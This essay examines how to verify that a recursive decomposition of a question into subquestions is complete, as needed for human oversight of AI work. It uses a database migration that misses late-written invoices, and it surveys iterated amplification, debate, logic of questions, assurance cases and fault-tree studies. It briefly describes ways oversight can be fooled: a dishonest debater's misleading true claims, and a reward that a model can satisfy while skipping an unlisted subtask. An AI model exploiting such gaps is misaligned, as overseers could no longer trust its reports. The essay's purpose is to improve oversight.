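# Verifying that a recursive decomposition of a task into subquestions is complete

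## What it means for a decomposition to be complete

Recursive decomposition means answering a large question by splitting it into smaller ones, and splitting those in turn, until a person can answer each piece directly. Researchers in AI safety took it up because AI systems produce more and more work that nobody can check as a whole. A person who can judge every piece and see how the pieces combine can in principle judge the whole, but only if the pieces cover the question. Someone who checks forty pieces of evidence and finds them all sound may still reach the wrong conclusion if the decomposition left out another relevant piece.

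Suppose that a company tells an AI agent to move its records from an old database to a new one, and that the agent reports a move without loss. The engineer who must accept or reject this report cannot compare millions of records by hand. So the agent backs its claim with five subquestions, each about how well the new database matches a snapshot that the agent took of the old one when the copy began:

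- Did every table arrive?
- Does every table have as many rows as in the snapshot?
- Do the values in the rows match?
- Do the links between records (from an order to its customer, say) still point to the right place?
- Did the copying program get through the snapshot without skipping anything?

The agent answers yes to all five, supports each answer with five further subquestions, and repeats this through four levels. All of its answers are true. Yet at two in the morning, while the copy was running, a scheduled billing job wrote the day's invoices to the old database. They were too late for the snapshot and never reached the new database, and none of the agent's questions covers them.

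The agent's structure of questions and subquestions is a *decomposition tree*. A *split* is a question together with the subquestions directly below it. A *leaf* is a subquestion that the agent breaks down no further and that the *judge* can answer directly. The judge is the engineer, or a model standing in for the engineer, and the judge's direct answers count as correct. Every split has a *combination rule*, which turns the answers to the subquestions into an answer to the question above them. At the top of the database tree, the rule is "yes if all five answers are yes". A tree's *width* is the number of subquestions per split and its *depth* is the number of levels of splits, so the database tree has width 5 and depth 4.

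### Factored cognition and iterated amplification

The research organisation Ought ran a research programme on this kind of tree under the name "factored cognition". Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a project page that lists work from 2018 to 2022, starts with a thought experiment about what a person with a computer could find out in 15 minutes if they could hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that the person sees its answers at once. Every copy then gets 100 assistants of its own, and so on, and the question is which problems would stay out of reach. Ought built software for trying this with people, and by 2022 had moved on to tools for chaining calls to language models. Its description of the contributors as agents "who don't know the big picture" matters for completeness because a helper whose whole task is to compare two row counts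 can't notice a billing job.

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) turned the same idea into a training method called iterated amplification. A person answers a hard question by putting subquestions to copies of a model and combining the replies. The model then learns to produce in one step the answer that the person and the copies reached together. At first the model's replies are random, so the person can answer only questions that need no help. The model learns those simple answers, which lets the person handle slightly harder questions, and the process repeats. On five algorithmic tasks, the method learned almost as fast as ordinary training on known correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the procedure that does the decomposing, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. But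 that procedure was a hand-coded algorithm, and Christiano and colleagues concede that the experiments do not show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

Their method also does not require complete splits. The answers to the subquestions only have to help "at all". If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, there is something to learn from. In one task, finding the shortest route through a network, the procedure chooses a first step by keeping the better of two candidates, which doesn't guarantee the best route. Their example of a real task compares two designs for a public transit system by usefulness, cost and possible risks. The tree works out usefulness and cost in some detail, then ends in an ellipsis. That is fine for training, but someone who has to accept or reject a transit plan would want to know what was left out.

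Iterated amplification spread quickly as a framework, and many of the schemes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) build on it. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge who rules on a small part of the argument, relies on the same kind of tree of subquestions.

### When a split is complete

A split is *complete* if the correct answers to its subquestions, whatever they are, settle the parent question under the combination rule. An *omission* is a missing subquestion that the split needs to be complete.

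Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give this a precise form for yes/no questions. Write x for the question, y for the list of subquestions y₁, y₂ and so on, z for a list of answers to them, and L for the function that gives the correct answer to any question. Their "one-step aggregator" M is a simple algorithm that all parties agree on in advance. It first accepts or rejects the split (x, y). If it rejects the split, it returns no answer at all. If it accepts, it returns yes or no for every possible z, and it must satisfy

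M(x, y, z) = L(x) whenever zᵢ = L(yᵢ) for every i.

The condition does not constrain what M returns when some of the answers are wrong. M may also reject complete splits that are hard to verify, but Li and colleagues assume that a human can easily confirm that the splits it accepts are complete. Most of the difficulty in verifying a decomposition therefore lies in deciding which splits to accept.

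Logicians had reached much the same condition decades earlier, with no AI in view. Leśniewski and Wiśniewski (2001), in *Reducibility of Questions to Sets of Questions*, study when one question "reduces" to a set of others. They start from direct answers, meaning possible answers that give just enough information, and set three conditions:

- The main question has a true direct answer exactly when every subquestion has one.
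- Any selection of one direct answer per subquestion entails some direct answer to the main question.
- No subquestion has more direct answers than the main question.

For yes/no questions, the first and last conditions hold automatically. The remaining condition, on selections of answers, is the same as completeness. Leśniewski and Wiśniewski call this condition efficacy.

Groenendijk and Stokhof (1990), in *Partitioning Logical Space*, treat a question as a partition of the set of all possible situations, with one cell for each complete answer. One question entails another if every cell of the first lies inside some cell of the second. For example, "Who is going to the party?" entails "Is John going to the party?" (Shan and ten Cate, *The Partition Semantics of Questions, Syntactically*). Overlaying the partitions of several questions combines them into a single question. On this account,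 a decomposition is complete if its subquestions, combined in this way, entail the parent question. Wiśniewski (2017), in *Generalized Entailments*, links this kind of entailment to the reduction of questions by proving that whenever a question reduces to a set of questions, the set entails it.

A cut-down version of the database case shows that the definitions agree. Assume that jobs can only add records and that nobody repairs the copy afterwards. There are two subquestions and four possible situations:

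| Did the whole snapshot arrive? | Did a job add records after the snapshot? | Does the new database hold everything the old one holds? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| yes | no | yes |
| yes | yes | no |
| no | no | no |
| no | yes | no |

With both subquestions in the list, the rule "yes if the snapshot arrived and no job added records" gives the right answer in every row, as Li and colleagues require. The decomposition also has efficacy, because every pair of answers entails an answer to the main question. And the two subquestions divide the possibilities into four cells, each with only one answer, "yes" or "no", in the last column.

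If we delete the subquestion about jobs, the first two rows have the same answer to the remaining subquestion but different answers to the main question, so no rule based on that subquestion alone can be right in both. "The whole snapshot arrived" entails neither answer to the main question, and its cell contains situations on both sides of the line. For every incomplete split, there are two situations that have the same answers to all the listed subquestions but different answers to the question being split.

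Li and colleagues take the correct answers as given, so on a night when no job ran, the shortened split would satisfy their equation by luck. A judge who doesn't know which row is the real one needs the logicians' definitions, which cover all the rows.

Which rows count as possible depends on what the judge already knows. Leśniewski and Wiśniewski illustrate this with the question of whether John is a teacher, a scholar or a clerk. If "none of these" is an allowed answer, the question reduces to three yes/no questions, one per occupation. If John is already known to be one of the three, any two of those questions are enough. Similarly, if the engineer knows that the company had suspended all scheduled jobs for the night, the second and fourth rows are ruled out and the question about the snapshot is enough. The same list can therefore be complete for one judge and incomplete for another.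 A gap can also be filled in more than one way, since any one of the three questions about John could be the one left out.

Completeness is easy to achieve, but it doesn't by itself make a question easier to judge. Any yes/no question is a complete split of itself, and Groenendijk and Stokhof show that every question with more than one possible answer is an overlay of yes/no questions. In a *complete tree*, therefore, every split must be complete and the judge must be able to evaluate every leaf.

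"Completeness" has another meaning in the theory of proof systems, and Li and colleagues use that meaning too. In that theory, a protocol is a set of rules under which one party defends a claim and another attacks it. The protocol is complete if an honest defender of a true claim can always win, and sound if an honest attacker can defeat a false claim with overwhelming probability. "Protocol completeness" is a safer name for the first property. A protocol can have both properties and still fail to catch omissions, because Li and colleagues assume in their soundness proof that every accepted split is complete.

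### Omissions, wrong answers and wrong rules

When the missing invoices are discovered, the engineer knows only that the top answer was false. An omitted subquestion could explain this, but so could a wrong answer at a leaf, such as the agent reporting that the customer table has all its rows when forty are missing. The combination rule could also be wrong. Suppose the top split had asked about scheduled jobs instead of, for example, the copying program's log, but its rule was "yes if at least four of the five answers are yes". The answer about the jobs would be the only no, so the top answer would still be yes.

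A wrong top-level answer can come from a wrong leaf answer, a bad combination of sub-answers, or a missing subquestion. If correcting every leaf answer makes the top-level answer correct, the error came from a leaf. If the top-level answer stays wrong, the error lies at the split where correct sub-answers first produce a wrong answer. If another rule for combining those sub-answers would give the correct answer in every possible situation, the agent asked the right questions but combined the answers badly. If no such rule exists, a subquestion is missing.

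Some safeguards catch wrong answers but not omissions. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the decomposing procedure returns a question mark when the answers to its subquestions are inconsistent or inconclusive. This is a sensible precaution because wrong answers often conflict with right ones, but it would miss the omission in the database tree, where the five yes answers don't conflict with anything.

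### Fixed lists and adaptive questioning

The agent wrote down each split as a fixed list of subquestions before it had any answers. Leśniewski and Wiśniewski call this the static case and contrast it with a dynamic one, in which later questions depend on earlier answers. Iterated amplification is dynamic because the person sees the answer to each subquestion before choosing the next. In the shortest-route task, the first subquestion is which stop comes first on the way from x to y. The second is how far that stop is from y, and it can't be phrased without knowing the stop. An engineer would similarly ask which jobs ran during the copy, and then whether each of those jobs wrote to the old database.

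Adaptive questioning saves work, since a fixed list would need a separate question for every job that might have run. An auditor of a fixed list has to check that every combination of answers settles the parent question, while an auditor of adaptive questioning has to check that the answers along every possible path settle it by the time the path ends. The record of a finished inquiry contains only the path the questioner took. That path is enough for a verdict on last night's migration if its answers settle the question, but a company that wants to reuse the procedure for its next migration has to check every path.

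Li and colleagues' trees are partly adaptive. Each split is a fixed list, but the tree usually grows during the debate.

### From single splits to the whole tree

If every split in a tree is complete, every combination rule is applied correctly and the judge answers every leaf correctly, then the top answer is correct. The proof is by induction on height, where a leaf has height 0 and any other question has a height one greater than that of its highest subquestion. The leaves have correct answers by assumption. Every other question has subquestions of smaller height, and if those have correct answers, the question does too, because its split is complete and its rule is applied correctly. In the database tree, the argument reaches the top after four steps.

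Leśniewski and Wiśniewski state the same step as a form of transitivity: if a question reduces to a set of questions, and each of those reduces to a further set, then the original question reduces to all the lower questions together. Their version with background facts holds those facts fixed throughout, a condition that is easy to violate in a large tree. If one branch relies on the old database being frozen during the copy and another relies on its being live, each may look complete by itself, but the two conditions can't both hold.

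The result also implies that if the top answer is false, there is at least one fault somewhere below it. A faulty tree can still have a true top answer. If the billing job had crashed that night, the agent's claim would have been true, but its tree would have been just as incomplete.

The assumptions are also demanding because they have to hold everywhere at once. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem in their experiments, where accuracy fell slightly with each extra level because a correct answer depended on several correct answers one level down. If each split in the database tree independently has a 99% chance of being complete, the chance that all of them are complete is only about 21%.

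That figure comes from counting the splits. There is 1 at the top, then 5, 25 and 125, for a total of 156. Below them are 5^4 = 625 leaves. In general, a full tree of width q and depth d has q^d leaves and (q^d − 1)/(q − 1) splits. A full audit of the database tree thus takes 781 judgements, or about 65 hours at five minutes each, and one more level would raise the number of judgements to 3,906. Li and colleagues say exhaustive checking takes q^d queries to the judge. This counts only the leaves, since in their framework the aggregator has already vetted the splits.

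Checking all 625 leaves would find every wrong answer but not a missing subquestion, which has no leaf to inspect. An engineer short of time will also be tempted to concentrate on leaves, because they are easy to check: the row counts either match or don't. But even if all 625 were correct, the engineer would know no more about the billing job than before. A leaf comparing the new database with the old one as it stood the next morning would have revealed the invoices, but that comparison was what the tree lacked. To find the omission, someone has to compare the top question with its five subquestions and think of a night on which all five answers are yes and records are still missing.

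## Checking one split for a missing subquestion

An auditor judging a split should look first at its form, because some forms rule out omissions whatever the subject, and recognising one takes seconds. If the form gives no guarantee, the auditor can look for a case in which every sub-answer is correct but the answer to the parent question is still wrong. If the auditor finds none, someone still has to decide directly whether the subquestions are enough.

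### Splits that are complete by their form

The simplest safe way to split a question is into a case and its opposite. An engineer who wants to know whether every invoice arrived can ask whether every paid invoice arrived and whether every unpaid one did. Each invoice is either paid or unpaid, so the two answers settle the question, and checking this requires no knowledge of accounting. The guarantee depends on exact wording. "Did every record from before two o'clock arrive?" and "Did every record from after two o'clock arrive?" leave out records written at exactly two o'clock, when a scheduled job is likely to start.

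Real arguments can come close to this form without having it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) studies a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The safety case's top claim is that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two claims support it: that the system would not help threat actors who use conventional cyberattacks, and that it poses no risk of novel ones. These leave a gap, even though conventional and novel attacks look like a case and its opposite. The first claim covers only help to threat actors, so a conventional attack that the system launched on its own would fall under neither claim. The gap does no harm in the paper, which deals only with misuse, but the top claim as worded is not limited to misuse.

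A split can also follow a list, and it is safe if something more reliable than the auditor's memory determines what belongs on the list. For example, the old database can print the names of all its tables. If it has 40 tables and the split has one subquestion for each, a short program can confirm that none is missing. In *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal for making arguments about the safety of engineered systems more rigorous, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) ask for evidence that the list is complete and that the claim "distributes" over it, meaning that the claim holds for the whole whenever it holds for each item. People tend to forget the second condition, which fails if, for instance, each of a patient's five medicines is safe but the combination is not.

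Induction works for lists of any length. Suppose the copying program worked through the snapshot in numbered batches. The auditor can prove that every batch arrived, without knowing how many there were, by showing that batch 1 arrived and that whenever a batch arrived, the next one did too. This proof covers only what was in a batch, so it doesn't cover the two o'clock invoices, which weren't in any batch.

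Requirements engineers, who work out what a planned system has to achieve, have collected forms like these for reuse. They start from broad goals and refine them into narrower ones, a line of work that van Lamsweerde, in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, surveys. In KAOS, one of the methods in this field, Darimont and van Lamsweerde (1996), in *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration*, introduced refinement patterns: general splits that a logician proves correct once, and that engineers then fill in with their own goals. One common pattern goes through a milestone. It splits the goal "if C, then sooner or later T" into two subgoals:

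- If C, then sooner or later M.
- If M, then sooner or later T.

The proof is that a system starting from C eventually reaches M, and from there it reaches T. An engineer who has written down only one of the subgoals can compare the refinement with the pattern to find the missing one.

Where no pattern fits, the engineer has to prove the individual split. *The SysML/KAOS Domain Modeling Approach* (2017) distinguishes AND refinements, where the system must achieve every subgoal, from OR refinements, where any one of them is enough. *SysML/KAOS Domain Models and B System Specifications* (2018) attaches proof obligations to each kind. For an AND refinement of a goal G into G₁ and G₂, the central one is

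(G₁-Post ∧ G₂-Post) ⇒ G-Post,

where "Post" stands for the condition that holds once the system has achieved the goal. For the database split, the five conditions together amount to "the new database matches the snapshot", and the condition to prove is "the new database holds everything the old one holds". The proof gets stuck because it needs one more premise, that the snapshot still holds everything the old database holds. That premise is very nearly the missing subquestion.

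### Looking for a counterexample

Most splits are written in ordinary language, with no pattern and no formal conditions. The auditor can still use the failed proof's method informally, by assuming that all the sub-answers are as stated but the answer above is wrong, and checking whether both can be true at once. For the database, the search goes like this.

1. Suppose that records are missing. Then there is at least one record, R, that is in the old database and not in the new one.
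2. The five yes answers mean that the new database matches the snapshot, so R isn't in the snapshot either.
3. Either the snapshot missed R, or R reached the old database later. The engineer knows that the agent's account could read every table and that the snapshot software is reliable, and rules out a miss.
4. So something wrote R to the old database after the snapshot. The engineer goes through everything that can write to it. The website was offline and the staff were asleep, but the scheduler was running, and its timetable has a billing job at two in the morning.

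The engineer needed to know almost nothing about the company until the last step. Working backwards from a missing record narrowed the search to late writes before anybody had to remember the scheduler. This is much easier than trying to think of a sixth question by looking at the first five.

The search also shows how to word the missing subquestion. "Did anything write to the old database after the snapshot?" covers every later write, including changes to existing records. "Did the billing job run?" would cover only that job, so the split would be incomplete again once somebody scheduled another job that writes to the old database.

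A counterexample proves that the split is incomplete, as long as the situation it describes is possible. Failing to find one proves the split complete only if the search covered every possible situation. A computer can sometimes do this. For example, twenty yes/no facts give about a million combinations, which a program can check quickly. But someone has to supply the twenty facts, and if scheduled jobs are not among them, the program won't find the invoices.

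So far the engineer has assumed that all the answers are yes. A strictly complete split must also settle the question when some answer is no, and the database split fails there too. If the copying program wrote some rows twice, the row counts don't match the snapshot, even though nothing is lost. *Towards Deriving Verification Properties* (2019) makes this distinction for goal trees, using the goal "keep safe" with the subgoals "monitor" and "accompany". Achieving both subgoals achieves the goal, but someone who goes unaccompanied is not necessarily unsafe. The article calls a decomposition "essential" only if failing a subgoal also means failing the goal. An engineer who only wants to avoid accepting a false report can accept the weaker kind, but one who rejects reports over a single no will sometimes reject a good migration.

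Bloomfield and Rushby's treatment of evidence suggests a rough version of the test for auditors in a hurry: would these answers look the same if the claim were false? They favour measures that compare how likely the evidence e is if a claim c is true with how likely it is if c is false, such as

(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)).

Suppose all five answers are certain to be yes if no records were lost, and that half of all lossy migrations lose records only through late writes, which would also produce five yes answers. The measure is then (1 − 0.5) / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.33 out of a maximum of 1. That is weak support to get from several hundred checks. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on these probabilities, and here the numbers would be guesses. But asking how likely five yes answers would be after a loss already points towards late writes.

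Whoever wrote the split is badly placed to find what it lacks. The agent left out scheduled jobs because it didn't think of them, and it may well miss them again when it checks. Bloomford and Rushby call any doubt that could overturn an argument a "defeater", and one way they look for defeaters is to build a "countercase", a full argument for the opposite of the top claim. Barrett and colleagues want outsiders to do this work because developers have "inevitable blindspots" about their own systems. For the migration, that could mean telling a second agent to argue that records were lost.

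### Asking whether the subquestions are enough

One can add completeness to the split as a question: do these subquestions, so answered, settle the question above? If the answers to the five original subquestions and this *sufficiency question* are all yes, the top answer follows from their form alone. The agent's omission is still there, but it is now a wrong answer to the sixth question, which somebody can challenge at a specific place in the tree.

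Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, needed this when they tried out debate with people as debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could make several correct claims with a misleading implication. The rules required the honest debater to pick one of the claims to argue about in the next round, but none of them was false. Their remedy, "meta-debate", adds a question to every argument: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" The honest debater can now pick that question and explain what is misleading. In a debate about the migration, a challenger would dispute the sixth answer instead of the five true ones.

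Barnes and Christiano's question is weaker than the sufficiency question because the judge only has to compare two answers. Five successful checks could make "nothing was lost" the more likely answer without proving it. Barnes and Christiano chose the comparison because it is often ambiguous whether a claim is "true". Meta-debate also depends on a challenger who knows what is missing, and in their later experiments debaters often knew that an argument was wrong without knowing where the error was.

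Engineers use a similar device in assurance cases, which are trees of claims with evidence at the bottom, meant to justify confidence in a system. In many assurance cases, the subclaims only make the parent claim likely. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive in the end, so that the subclaims entail the parent. In their example, three subclaims support the claim that a software test was sound: the method for judging test results is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the tested software is the software that will run. These don't entail the parent, since something else could have spoiled the test. So Bloomfield and Rushby add a "side claim" that nothing else threatens the test's soundness. This side claim needs its own evidence, much like the analysis engineers do to identify hazards.

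If an engineer can't yet support the side claim, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a placeholder labelled "something missing here", which stays in the case as a reminder. A migration agent could do the same. They also recommend working out a list like the three threats once, as a "theory" of sound testing that others can review separately. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes these theories as reusable templates, which makes them similar to the KAOS patterns. However, a theory of sound testing depends on reviewers who know about testing, as well as on logic.

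Without a side claim, the reader of an assurance case may not know how the subclaims are supposed to combine. Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing such arguments, leaves the logical reading of a decomposition to expert judgement, as *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) points out.

Each added question is one more thing to get right. Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence in the top claim of a seven-component fragment of their safety case required 99.3% confidence in each component. By the same arithmetic, if errors are independent, the five database answers and the sufficiency question would each need about 99.1%. The five answers can reach that, since they come from comparing data, but it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure that a list of five questions has no gap.

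### Where the regress stops

If five answers needed a sixth to establish that they were enough, it may seem that the six need a seventh. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), turned this worry into a story. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a piece of geometry:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
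- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles gets it to accept another statement, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise still doesn't accept Z and asks for D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Then it asks for E. Months later Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise thinks they have reached a thousand and one steps, with several million to go.

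Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, say that nobody replied to the story in print during Carroll's lifetime. Philosophers of logic now regard it as a classic. The usual lesson, which Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* also draws, is that premises prove nothing without a rule for drawing conclusions from them, and that adding the rule as another premise doesn't remove the need for it.

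The seventh question is therefore pointless for splits. A judge who accepts the five answers and accepts that they settle the matter only has to draw the conclusion, which is a step to take rather than another question to ask. In a decomposition tree, that step is applying the combination rule.

Another regress is not pointless. It arises when the judge cannot answer the sufficiency question directly, so the agent has to support it with subquestions. Suppose the agent has added a question about late writes and argues that its list of possible writers is complete. It says that only the website, the staff and the scheduler can write to the old database because only three accounts have write permission, and it supports the count of three by pointing to the three entries in the permission table. Each of these steps is a split that could omit something, so each raises a sufficiency question with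 new content. For example, an administrator might be able to write without appearing in the table.

A finite tree must contain a split that the judge accepts as sufficient without further support. If every sufficiency question were split further, and every such split raised its own sufficiency question, the branch would never end. Li and colleagues' one-step aggregator makes this kind of judgment when it accepts or rejects each split before the answers come in.

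An auditor therefore has to judge some question directly, but has some choice about which one. It is much easier to judge whether the database's log of all its writes would show a late invoice than whether five questions are enough for a migration without loss. A good decomposition of the sufficiency question ends in questions of the easier kind.

### Automated checks

In recent systems, a language model usually gives the verdict in an automated check. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) describes a method for estimating how far to trust an AI agent's work. A model splits each claim into subclaims that are meant to be "individually necessary and jointly sufficient", so that the claim is equivalent to all of its subclaims together. The model may also restate a general claim in terms of the case at hand. Both steps are intended to preserve this equivalence, but they don't guarantee it.

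The article's example shows how a split could miss a subquestion. An agent has repaired an off-by-one bug in a function that computes averages. The split replaces the claim "The reported bug has been resolved" with "the modified loop processes every intended index exactly once". But an average is a sum divided by a count. If the function adds up all the numbers correctly and then divides by a count that is one too low, the claim about the loop is true but the average is still wrong.

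*ASTRA* (2026), a framework for training models to use tools, generates questions together with subquestions and answers, and explicitly checks each decomposition for sufficiency. Its "task completeness" score is 1 if the subquestions and their answers are sufficient to solve the main question, and 0 if not. This is the right check, but *ASTRA* averages the score with three others, which rate whether the listed dependencies between subquestions are correct, whether the subquestions are indivisible, and whether their order makes sense. A decomposition that omits a needed subquestion but gets full marks otherwise therefore scores 0.75, higher than the 0.7 for a complete one that averages 0.6 on the other three. This may be tolerable for selecting training data, but an auditor should require sufficiency regardless of the other scores.

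The omission can also affect training. Part of the reward in *ASTRA* is the share of listed subtasks that the model solves. A subtask that isn't on the list doesn't count, so a model can skip it and still get full marks on this part of the reward.

*If We May De-Presuppose* (Roy Dipta and Ferraro, 2025) describes a narrower check than one for sufficiency, which looks for facts that a subquestion takes for granted. To check the claim that a Bollywood film won an Oscar in 1928, a model might ask which Bollywood film it was, and so fail to notice that there were no Oscars before 1929. Their method has a model rewrite such questions so that it first asks whether there was an Oscar in 1928. On a set of claims from Wikipedia that came with lists of subclaims, the generated questions covered about 89% of the subclaims, as judged by another language model. Roy Dipta and Ferraro did not check by hand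 whether the rewritten questions were free of presuppositions.

Rewriting the questions had a mixed effect on whether the claims were judged correctly, and most of the benefit came from splitting the claims into subquestions. With one prompt, accuracy on biomedical claims rose from 72.3% to 76.7% when the model was given subquestions, and to 77.7% after the questions were rewritten. With the same prompt, accuracy on Wikipedia claims rose from 73.4% to 78.2% with subquestions, then fell to 76.4% after the rewriting.

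A presupposition check wouldn't find the billing job either. "Does every table have as many rows as in the snapshot?" presupposes that a snapshot exists, which is true. The harmful assumption is that the snapshot still matched the old database in the morning. No subquestion presupposes this, and it is assumed only when inferring the top answer from the five answers.

Relevance is easier to check than sufficiency, and a system that verifies subquestions may check little besides relevance. *FaVe* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) generates eight sets of subquestions for a question and picks the best. Half of a set's score depends on how many of its subquestions a model considers relevant, and reaches its maximum at five. The other half depends on how well a search engine can find documents that answer the subquestions. The agent's five database questions would get the maximum score for relevance.

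Kim and colleagues train the model that writes the subquestions partly on coverage. The training questions come with human-written answers, so a second model can count how many of the claims in those answers the system reproduces, and the training favours sets of subquestions that lead to more of them. On one collection of open-ended questions, the final answers contained 15.3% of the reference claims, compared with 11.3% for a method that asks one subquestion at a time. More than four fifths of the reference claims were still absent, which could be due to a missing subquestion or a failure in the search or the answering. Measuring coverage this way also requires a reference answer, and nobody has one for last night's migration.

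*TaReD* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works with a library of hundreds of tools, arranged in a tree by function. Before splitting a task, the agent searches this tree and, in a step called "Sufficient", judges whether the capabilities it has found are enough to proceed. If they aren't, it stops. If they are, it either carries out the task or splits it into subtasks. Because this step comes before any subtasks exist, it can't check whether they cover the task. The closest thing to a completeness check comes after the subtasks are done, when the agent judges from the actual results whether the parent goal is satisfied. In the migration, the agent could notice the invoices at this point, but only if it compared the new database with the current state of the old one rather than with the snapshot.

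Mao and colleagues' agent completed 69.3% of difficult tasks in a simulated environment of everyday apps, compared with 46.7% for an earlier recursive method. Their comparisons indicate that the gain came from how the agent finds tools. With a fixed selection of tools, 12% of tasks showed strong evidence that a necessary tool was missing. So the procedure addresses missing tools, but not missing subtasks.

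### Undecidability and the qualification problem

A formal proof would free the auditor from relying on a model's verdict. If the question and its subquestions are written in a logical language, a program can search for a proof that the answers entail the conclusion. If the statements only combine a fixed list of yes/no facts, the program can always settle the matter by checking every case. First-order logic also allows statements about "every record" or "some record", with no limit on the number of records. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed independently in 1936 that no procedure can decide every case in this logic. If the answers entail the conclusion, a systematic search will eventually find a proof. If they don't, the search may run forever, so after a week without a result the auditor can't tell whether the split is incomplete or the proof is just long.

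This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because the auditor needs a verdict on only one split, not a method for all possible splits. The problem is also decidable again for a fixed number of records. Alternatively, the auditor can require the agent to prove that its split is complete. Checking a finished proof is mechanical, even though finding one may be hard, so the engineer can refuse any split that comes without a proof.

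However, a proof can only be about the situation as someone has described it, and the description may also have a gap. Suppose the agent writes Old for the set of records in the old database, Snap for the set in the snapshot and New for the set in the new database. It states that Snap = Old and New = Snap, and proves that New = Old. A proof checker accepts this immediately. But Old has no time attached to it, so the description cannot represent a record that arrives at two in the morning. The split is therefore complete under this description, even though invoices are missing from the company's actual database.

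John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called the general difficulty the qualification problem. To cross a river in a rowing boat, one needs unbroken oars that fit the rowlocks and a boat that does not leak. However long the list of conditions becomes, someone can think of another. McCarthy's technique of circumscription formalises the assumption that the only obstacles are those that follow from the stated facts. People make this assumption all the time and could hardly act without it, but it is a default that one more fact can overturn. An agent that reasoned this way about the migration would conclude that nothing wrote to the old database, because nobody had mentioned anything that did.

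The engineer can at least choose a check that depends less on someone's list. Asking about the website, the staff and the scheduler one by one works only if nothing else writes to the database. A log of writes also includes those from sources nobody thought of. But the engineer still has to know that the log is complete, and some databases can skip logging when a program loads many records at once.

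## Estimating what has been left out

If the form of a split doesn't guarantee that it is complete, the auditor depends on someone noticing the missing subquestions. People are bad at this, and so were the language models that researchers tested in 2025. An auditor can sometimes estimate how many subquestions everyone has overlooked, even though nobody can list them.

### Missing branches in a fault tree

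A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used one for a car that fails to start. The full version had six named causes, such as the battery and the ignition system, and a seventh branch for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch accounted for. Some saw a version with three of the six causes removed. The experimenters told everyone that the named causes probably didn't cover all possibilities.

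Anyone who allowed for the missing causes would have moved their share of the failures to "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the averages, with the figure that a full adjustment would have produced:

| Group | Causes removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share after full adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 93 students | none | 7.8% | |
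| 29 students | starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel system, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | none | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The third group of students assigned 22.7% to everything not on their list. Students who saw the full tree assigned more than that to the battery alone.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, as almost as insensitive to the deletions as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the removed causes' share to "all other problems", while the students who saw the same tree moved 16%. The groups of mechanics were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't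 adjust fully.

In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought starting failures of any kind were less likely. If the same happens with decompositions, an engineer who reads the agent's five questions will worry less about lost records because the list doesn't mention late writes.

Researchers disagree about the cause. The original explanation was that people judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind, so an unlisted cause seems unlikely. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this against two alternatives: that the categories are ambiguous, and that people believe the tree because it comes from a credible source. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* proposes a simpler explanation, that people start by giving every listed branch the same probability and then adjust too little. With seven branches, "all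 other problems" starts at 14%, and with four it starts at 25%. If people then adjusted by the same proportion, the students' 7.8% would become 13.7%, close to the 14.0% that the first shortened tree produced. The other two groups raised their figure by more than this, so the length of the list can't fully explain the effect.

It is probably a large part of it, though, and *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* found the bias even among top experts in decision analysis. An auditor should therefore put little weight on anyone's estimate of the chance that "something else" went wrong, because that estimate depends partly on how many items are listed. But the car experiment doesn't show that people can't find missing causes when they look for them, because participants were asked to assign percentages, not to name what was missing. A student who gave 14% to "all other problems"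 might well have thought of the ignition if asked how else a car could fail to start.

### Missing lines in a text

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can spot omissions. It gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers removed, and told them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed code changes. A model scored 100 only if it named every missing item and nothing else.

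Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average score, 71.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6, GPT-4o 42.0 and Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, 14.7. No model scored above 40 on the code changes. Three of the models also had to find lines from *Harry Potter* that the researchers had inserted into the documents. All three scored about 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the code. Their scores were 56.9% lower on average when they had to find missing lines instead.

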